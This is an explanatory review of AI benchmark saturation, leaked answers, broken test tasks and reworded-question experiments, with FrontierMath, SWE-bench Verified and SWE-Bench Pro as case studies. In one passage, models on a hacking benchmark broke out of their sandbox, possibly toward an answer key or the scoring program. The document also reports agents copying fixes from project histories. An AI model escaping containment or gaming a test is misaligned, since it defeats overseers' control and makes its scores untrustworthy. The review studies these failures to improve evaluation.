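Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth scores 92%. The effective size is 20, the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0736) / 20) = 0.078, and R is 0.03 / 0.078, or about 0.39, which gives an index of about 0.86. In the study, an index from 0.7 to 0.9 counts as high saturation and anything above that as very high. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

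This is close to the ordinary calculation for comparing two scores, except for the first step, which has a very large effect on the result.

| Effective size used for the 400 questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (the full n) | 1.7 points | 1.72 | 0.05 | Low |
| 20 (n^0.5, the study's choice) | 7.8 points | 0.39 | 0.86 | High |
| 1 (test size ignored) | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |

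Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of n, the number of questions, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. There is also a statistical case for reducing n somewhat, since questions often come in related groups, as in DROP, and leaderboards mix results from different set-ups. But these reasons don't support the square root in particular. It makes the standard error 4.5 times larger on a test of 400 questions and 10 times larger on a test of 10,000.

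When the researchers used the full n instead, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they ignored test size, 23.3% stayed in the same category, and when they compared the first-ranked model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring category. The study is therefore good evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence of how many are saturated. Using the full n can only lower the index, so it could reduce the count of 29 but not increase it.

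The categories also don't match the usual test of significance. When two scores are 1.96 standard errors apart, just enough to pass that test, the index is only 0.02. In the example above, using the full n gives "low" saturation even though the two models' scores don't differ significantly. The opposite happens with LiveCodeBench, a programming test that the study lists with 1,000 questions. Its index of 0.77 puts it among the 29 in the saturated group, yet its first and fifth models are 3.9 points apart, which is about 2.9 standard errors by the ordinary formula and so a significant difference.

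### What predicted saturation

| Hypothesis: which benchmarks saturate faster | Number in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public ones, compared with private ones | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English-only ones, compared with multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | English-only ones were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or hybrid ones, compared with human-written ones | Not stated | Expert-written ones were less saturated at similar ages; fully synthetic ones were too new to judge |
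| Closed-ended ones such as multiple choice, compared with free-form answers | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used ones | All 60 | Age mattered somewhat; popularity did not once age was taken into account |
| Templated ones, compared with varied ones | 14 and 46 | No significant difference |

The paper's summary gives the most emphasis to the first result, because many developers keep test questions secret in the hope of making a benchmark last. That result rests on four private benchmarks. If secrecy had no effect and half of all benchmarks were saturated, a group of four would still contain at most one saturated benchmark almost a third of the time. Even a result that made secrecy look very effective would therefore have proved little. Akhtar and colleagues' advice against relying on secrecy alone is better supported, because hiding the answers prevents leakage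 but does not stop models from getting better at the task.

A benchmark's age is the best-supported predictor of saturation, though the effect is modest. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties. The other was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index is always lower for a larger test when the two scores are the same. The researchers suggest that developers who keep optimising for a fixed target converge on the same score, but they acknowledge that a single snapshot cannot establish the cause. Models have also had longer to improve at whatever an old benchmark tests.

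According to the abstract, expert curation protects against saturation, but the body of the paper claims only that it "may improve robustness" and leaves age as a possible explanation. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, had stayed unsaturated for years. But Math-500, which the study also classes as written by experts, has a saturation index of 0.92.

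### Ties well below the ceiling

The paper calls a benchmark saturated only when the best models' scores are nearly identical and close to the highest score the benchmark allows, such as 99%. If the scores are nearly identical but well below that maximum, such as 79%, the benchmark has stagnated.

The index cannot distinguish benchmarks that models have mastered from those on which scores have stagnated, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit leakage, has an index of 0.99, higher than Math-500's, although the best models scored about 79% on it. So at least one of the 29 "saturated" benchmarks had stagnated without being mastered.

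Stagnation can have several causes. The leading models may share a weakness that a new training method will remove, and the benchmark will then separate them again. The test may be too small or noisy to detect real differences. The grading may also be wrong, as on SWE-bench Verified, where some graders rejected working solutions.

Models can also tie at low scores. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, and the other four models settled none. The saturation formula gives 0.78 for these scores, almost the same as for LiveCodeBench, even though every model failed on at least 97% of the conjectures. Anyone who uses the index should print the top score beside it.

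### FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath because leading models were already getting similar scores on older mathematics tests such as MATH and GSM8K. It launched in November 2024 with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers of difficulty, and the best models solved fewer than 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might resist AI for several years. Within months, reasoning models were doing well enough that Epoch added a fourth tier. For this tier, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. When Tier 4 launched on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath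 Tier 4* (2026), which the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 published fourteen months after that launch, on the day the last problem was solved.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
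| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

The first and last rows come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. These changes can explain only a little of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on any of the 19 faulty problems, the launch score on the other 31 would have been about 8%.

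Tier 4 was too small to rank similar models even when it was far from saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19% a margin of 6 points either way, because only 48 problems counted towards it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. On the revised test, 41 problems count. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of them (97.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 37 (90.2%), a difference of about 1.4 standard errors.

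量子位 also explains that when Epoch says models have solved all of Tier 4, it is counting every attempt by every model. Each problem has been solved at least once, but not necessarily all by the same model.

Models now score near the maximum on other tests too. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles that had lasted so well in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that models were becoming too capable for hacking benchmarks to measure. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in an update for the evaluation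 organisation METR that models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that testing those skills was becoming more difficult.

### Has accuracy done its job?

A saturated benchmark can be read as evidence that the models can now do the task, and that accuracy was an adequate measure of their progress. Akhtar and colleagues accept this reading where the benchmark is valid, and call saturation neutral in itself. FrontierMath fits the reading quite well. Its success rate gave a clear answer to whether AI could solve such problems, and a table of ten measures would not have made that answer clearer.

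The main alternative explanation is leakage, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems that counted. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference was not significant. This result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro but does not cover the later models. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem, gave some qualitative evidence about it when he said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

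However, the same model that scored 97.6% on Tier 4, where the problems have known answers, scored only about 3% on the Erdős conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that part of this gap comes from the format. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. They also chose the conjectures for their difficulty and importance. Still, although accuracy was a good summary of performance on Tier 4, a reader who took it as a measure of mathematical research ability would have badly overestimated the model's score on the conjectures.

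### Replacing the test

The usual response to saturation is to build a harder benchmark. The 60 benchmarks in the study include several along with their successors: GLUE and SuperGLUE for language understanding, MMLU and MMLU-Pro for academic subjects, and two versions of TerminalBench for agents at a command line. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) observes that new benchmarks now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity". The article is about Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who considers benchmarks deeply flawed and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

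FrontierMath Erdős is a carefully made example. The conjectures were unsolved when Adamczewski and Bloom chose them, so no model could have memorised a full solution, and the Lean checker leaves almost no doubt about the marking. They deliberately kept the plain success rate because companies had been announcing AI solutions to famous problems without saying how many others their models had tried, which the paper calls "a numerator without a denominator". A fixed list with one attempt per problem and a $300 limit supplies the denominator. For showing how often models succeed, accuracy is better than the more detailed but selective announcements that came before it.

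Replacing a test has drawbacks, though. The new scores cannot extend the old trend line, and a test hard enough to last may at first be too hard to distinguish between models, as four scores of zero show. Testing one model on all 68 conjectures can cost over $20,000. Harder tests also tend to be less like ordinary use, so a firm that wants help with its accounts will learn very little from a model's record on unsolved conjectures.

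Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, and publishing confidence intervals along with the spread of the top scores. Both steps take little effort and would prevent many unsupported claims of a new record. Their advice to refresh the questions regularly has less evidence to support it. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do this, yet they scored high on the index. The paper's main examples of resistant designs, Dynabench, BIG-Bench and HELM, are not in its sample.

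### Reading other measures from the same test

A saturated test still produces information besides the score. In ARC-AGI-3, models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the cost of each run and the number of actions the model took. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Whether the test is saturated also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps. Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests, but 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard scaffold, which carried forward only the notes Astra saved.

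First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on new research problems in each round, reports several measures from the start. In October 2026, thirty expert reviewers graded solutions to ten problems for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. A lead of two problems out of ten is too small to mean much, but ProofCouncil cost about fifty times as much ($1,888 compared with $36), a difference too large to be due to chance. Reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of Astra's, and a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average scores for exposition. A mathematician deciding which system to use, or whether to trust either one to write a paper, would find these figures more useful than the number of correct answers. Researchers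 have also measured other qualities on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published results, after agents saturated it.

Some measures remain more useful than others once a test is saturated. Cost and speed are as easy to measure at 98% accuracy as at 50%. Consistency is still worth checking, because a model with 97.6% accuracy could have a pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times out of five, as low as 89%. But measures that depend on mistakes require a test that models still fail fairly often. Astra got one problem wrong on Tier 4, and one error is too few to estimate how often a model guesses instead of abstaining, or how confident it is when it is wrong.

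Akhtar and colleagues argue that models with the same score may still differ in robustness and calibration, but they did not measure either. They cite parallel work in which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that scores become much less sensitive to small changes in the experiment as a benchmark saturates. If that holds widely, robustness measures will reveal less about models that score near the maximum.

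Combining many benchmarks into one score does not necessarily separate the leaders either. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on one such combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Dividing the index by subject can be more informative. Lee did this in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

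All of these readings assume that the evaluator knows the highest achievable score, which nobody knew for the original Tier 4. OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch then had two AI models screen the problems for faults and mathematicians check each one. A model that solved every sound problem but was marked wrong on every faulty one would have scored 62%. Several such models would have tied, and the leaderboard would have shown stagnation on a test they had already mastered.

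## Audits of test questions: leaked answers, faulty marking and shortcuts

An audit of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 uncovered their faults. AI models screened the problems, and mathematicians then checked them. Such an audit can show that an accuracy score is wrong, which comparing leaderboard scores usually can't. Auditors have found leaked answers, correct work marked as wrong, and questions that a model can get right without the skill they are supposed to test.

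### How answers leak

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes for leaks because a precaution that stops one kind of leak may do nothing about another.

| Route | What reaches the model | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, even if reworded or translated | A public test ends up in web pages used for training | Keeping the test private |
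| Derivative | The document behind the question | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The later outcome | A model "predicts" a gene's role after training on news of the discovery | Questions still unresolved when training ends |
| Distributional | The pattern of the questions | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Changing the names and numbers |
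| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | An agent finds the fix in a project's version history | Isolating the agent and reading its transcript |

Keeping a test private blocks only the direct route. This supports the advice of Akhtar and colleagues not to rely on secrecy alone.

The distributional route is a borderline case. A pupil who practises a hundred problems about trains will do better on the next one, and we would not usually call that cheating. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

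Acquired leakage matters more now that agents search the web and run commands. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades it by what a search returns. The mildest case is a web address containing the benchmark's name, and the worst is a page with both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer. Benchmark makers cannot rule out this leakage in advance, because it depends on what each agent does in each run.

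Evaluators can cut off network access, but even this can fail. In July 2026, models taking a hacking benchmark broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and into outside systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key or was aimed at the scoring program. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so the incident is not evidence of how often such break-ins happen.

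Scores can also rise without a leak, through repeated tuning against one test set. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, so if the versions' errors were independent, the top-scoring version would reach nearly 83% on average by chance. It would score about 80% on new questions.

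### How auditors look for leaks

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they look for signs of leaked answers in the model's behaviour. The most direct method is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and compare the scores. A model that has memorised answers should do worse on the new set, but so will one that hasn't if the new questions are harder. An easier method is to keep the old questions but change the names or numbers in them. Angulo and colleagues advise evaluators to choose the changes before scoring and to publish both scores with uncertainty intervals.

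Auditors can also compare questions by date. If a model's training data ends in March, it can't have seen questions published in April, so a sharp fall in accuracy between the two months is suspicious. They can also compare questions by their similarity to the training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most like the training data and those least like it. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the types of problem that are common in training data are probably also easier.

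Another method is to ask a model to complete a test item from memory. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes such an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Experts split each task description into pieces, ordered from vague to specific, and the model received them one at a time without the program's code. The researchers distinguished four levels of recall: none, the names of the affected files or functions, the logic of the fix, and the text of the fix or its tests. Reciting the text is strong evidence of a leak, but naming the right file is weaker evidence because a model might guess it from general knowledge of a popular project.

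Automated leak detectors are less dependable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes trials under the conditions auditors face, with small benchmarks and models trained in several stages. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a test has not leaked.

### Two re-tests with new questions

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the classifiers scored as well on new pictures. They gathered 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new sets.

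| ImageNet model | Original test | New test | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the order of the models hardly changed. The better models, which were mostly the newer ones, tended to lose less. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This is evidence against repeated tuning as the cause of the drop, because the newest models came after the most tuning and should have lost the most.

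Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Paid workers had labelled them by picking out the pictures that matched a given word. When the researchers built a test set from the pictures that workers picked most often, models scored on average 2 points higher than on the original test instead of 12 points lower, though all the pictures in both sets had correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced much of the fall to a bias in how the re-test had matched new pictures to old ones (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

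Language models are more exposed because test questions can end up in their training data. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, was an obvious candidate for such a leak. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models.

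The researchers took unusual care to make the two sets equally hard. Writers produced 2,108 problems, each with a specified number of solution steps. A second group solved them without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers dropped any problem where the two answers differed. They dropped others so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

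The worst models still scored 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. For example, Phi-2 scored 6% lower but solved more than half of the new problems.

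Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' good results: their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they saw the old ones. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for just one model.

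They also checked whether leakage explained the drops. A model that has trained on a text usually assigns it a higher probability, and models that assigned GSM8K's test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability and their scores hardly dropped, although their published training data is known to contain a few of the problems. Developers may have inflated scores without any leak by training on similar problems, or by keeping whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K, which would mislead leaderboard readers in much the same way.

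### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

The most consequential audit of recent years concerns SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes its own fix. It passes if hidden tests confirm that the bug is gone and everything else still works. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched models.

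OpenAI withdrew the SWE-bench Verified test on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

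| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details the task never mentions | 35.5% | The tests call a function by the name "get_annotation", which a solver could only guess |
| Wide tests, which check for extra work | 18.8% | The task describes one of three faults, but the tests cover all three |
| Other | 5.1% | |
| Total | 59.4% | |

The total is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, since nobody re-examined the other 362. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones, because it began with tasks that a model had failed.

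A model that failed all 82 tasks could score at most 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the leader's 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the task never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web software the task involved, had gained this setting around version 4.1. A correct answer to a broken question can be good evidence of leakage, because skill alone is unlikely to produce it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the total rise over the previous six months.

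OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, adapting its approach along the way. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix after seeing a fragment of the description. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

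This is convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much their scores benefited, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected exposure to it. It stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of exposure using the same questioning.

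### The successor

Within a day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the benchmark based on an audit of 100 of its tasks, apparently done with much help from the model Claude. The tasks were a random sample, so the audit could also catch tests that were too easy to pass, and these turned out to be common. One task required letting people register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another task's tests would fail a correct solution, because the project's own code contained a mistake when the benchmark's makers copied the tests.

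In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its own audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

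The top score of 80.3% is higher than the 72.6% a model would get by passing all the sound tasks and none of the 200 broken ones. The leader passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of them must have been broken. Tests that checked too little could account for some of these, but the agents' review found only about 30 such tasks. In the others, the model must have guessed or remembered something that the task did not state. Broken tasks therefore lower the score in some cases and raise it in others, and nobody can tell from the total which effect is larger.

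OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people rely on, and Ganhotra objects that it did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores. But others reached compatible results. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, a clear case of acquired leakage.

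### Wrong answer keys and shortcuts

Faulty marking affects mathematics tests as well as programming ones. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Mantell and Stewart, the revision that followed dealt with errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and 5 deletions in the three lower tiers alone.

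MMLU, a much older multiple-choice test of academic subjects, also contains errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Yue and Vance, who gave 12 models 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. But this method would have caught only 34 of 85 errors that an earlier expert review had corrected. It also can't catch a wrong key that some of the models have memorised, because those models would give the same answer as the key.

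As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of the questions they get wrong. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, and models always lose those points. Those questions account for a tenth of the failures of a model with 50% accuracy and half the failures of a model with 90% accuracy. Anyone who builds a harder test by collecting the questions that models fail will collect many of the faulty ones too.

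Removing shortcuts can have the same side effect. VQA v2 is a test of questions about pictures, each with answers from ten people. A model can guess many of the answers from simple associations, such as bananas being yellow. An earlier project, VQA-CE, derived rules of this kind from the training questions and looked for test questions on which they fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the rules fail on 29.5% of the 214,354 validation questions. The project also labelled questions to which no rule applied as "hard". The official answers to the hard questions were disputed in 34.7% of cases, compared with 9.9% for the rest. In one extreme case, only one of the ten people gave the official answer, "photoshop". A low score on the hard questions may therefore partly reflect bad labels rather than poor vision. Tests of agents also have shortcuts, and researchers have found both shortcuts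 and errors in CORE-Bench.

### How benchmark makers justify their tests

A test with no leaked answers or marking errors can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark makers deal with this problem of construct validity. A keyword search and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 benchmarks and recorded the design of each.

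Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. About half (53.4%) came with some evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most benchmarks (81.3%) were scored at least partly by exact matching against an answer key, and 40.7% were scored only that way.

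The review makes eight recommendations and applies them to GSM8K as an example.

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear, but reading and logic are not measured separately |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic can cost points, so the test should include a calculator |
| Choose representative questions | Varied and checked by people, but without reworded versions |
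| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | No problem, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret reserve of questions; scores later fell on new ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the test's validity | Little on how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics but doubtful as a test of "logical reasoning". Their percentages are approximate because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. It covers what papers report about their design, so it doesn't measure how many questions are faulty.

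### A second score on clean questions

Reporting calibration, consistency and cost alongside accuracy does not solve the problem of leakage. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a 1,000-question test unaided but has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It gets those 200 right plus 480 of the other 800, for an accuracy of 68%. It probably also answers the memorised questions with high confidence, in the same way each time and without long reasoning, so its calibration, consistency and cost may look better than they should. A second accuracy score on the 800 clean questions gives the right figure of 60%.

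Ganhotra would make a second score part of a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report how people checked the questions, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions they took against leakage, and the score on any cleaner part of the test. Companies would do the same for their internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have already mentioned signs of memorisation in notes to their programming scores, at the launches of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 respectively, but both kept their headline numbers.

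Angulo and colleagues propose a shorter form with four fields, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry. Two outside coders checked 41 model reports and evaluation papers against it and found that none dealt with all five routes of leakage. But the coders often disagreed about which fields applied, so the form is probably not yet clear enough to serve as a standard.

A second score from questions that haven't leaked is not always available. New questions cost money, and they start to leak once people publish them. Choosing old questions that seem clean relies on detectors that are often wrong. A score on new questions may also differ from the original because the new questions are easier or harder, as with the ImageNet pictures.

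Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that the faults often don't change how models rank. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. FrontierMath's scores rose after the corrections, but the order of the models stayed similar.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more detailed audit of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 examined the answer keys of 612 questions, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or that all 12 tested models had missed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, still rejected it for 125 of them. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models previously tied at 86.83% moved 0.3 points apart. The auditor was a language model and may share some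 of the tested models' mistakes, but the result agrees with the other audits.

This reply is stronger for faulty keys than for leaks. Most good models lose the same point to a wrong key, whereas a leak helps only the models that saw the question. On GSM1k, the Phi and Mistral models fell relative to rivals with similar GSM8K scores, which changed the ranking. Even a small uneven effect can decide which model comes first when the leaders are within a point of each other.

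Some readers need an accurate score as well as a correct ranking. OpenAI uses evaluation results in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director needs to know how many faults the model will fix.

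## Experiments that repeat or reword the same questions

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2020, tests language models much as engineers test ordinary software. One kind of CheckList test changes an input in a way that should not matter and counts how often the output changes anyway. Suppose a program labels tweets as positive or negative, and a passenger tweets thanks to an airline for a seat on another flight to Chicago. If replacing Chicago with Dallas changes the label, the program fails the test.

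This test needs no answer key because it only compares a program's outputs with each other. But a program that labels every tweet positive would pass it. CheckList therefore also includes simple sentences with known answers, and changes that should push the label in a known direction. In later experiments, researchers ask each question in several wordings and count how many of those wordings the model answers correctly.

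### Six benchmarks in several wordings

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models on reworded questions. The language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote new versions of each question by reordering clauses, swapping synonyms or adopting a tone such as casual or polite. The researchers discarded versions that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. Two other language models and a program that checks whether one sentence implies another then screened out versions that had changed the meaning. People who checked 1,072 pairs of original and reworded questions agreed with the automatic verdict 97% to 98% of the time. Every question that stayed in the study had at least five wordings, and the typical question had between seven and ten.

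For each model, the study labels a question reliable if the model got every wording right, absent if it got every wording wrong, and brittle if it got only some wordings right.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy on the original wording | Reliable | Brittle | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 618 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.0% | 93.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 471 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% |
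| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 902 | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 106 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 634 | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 600 | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

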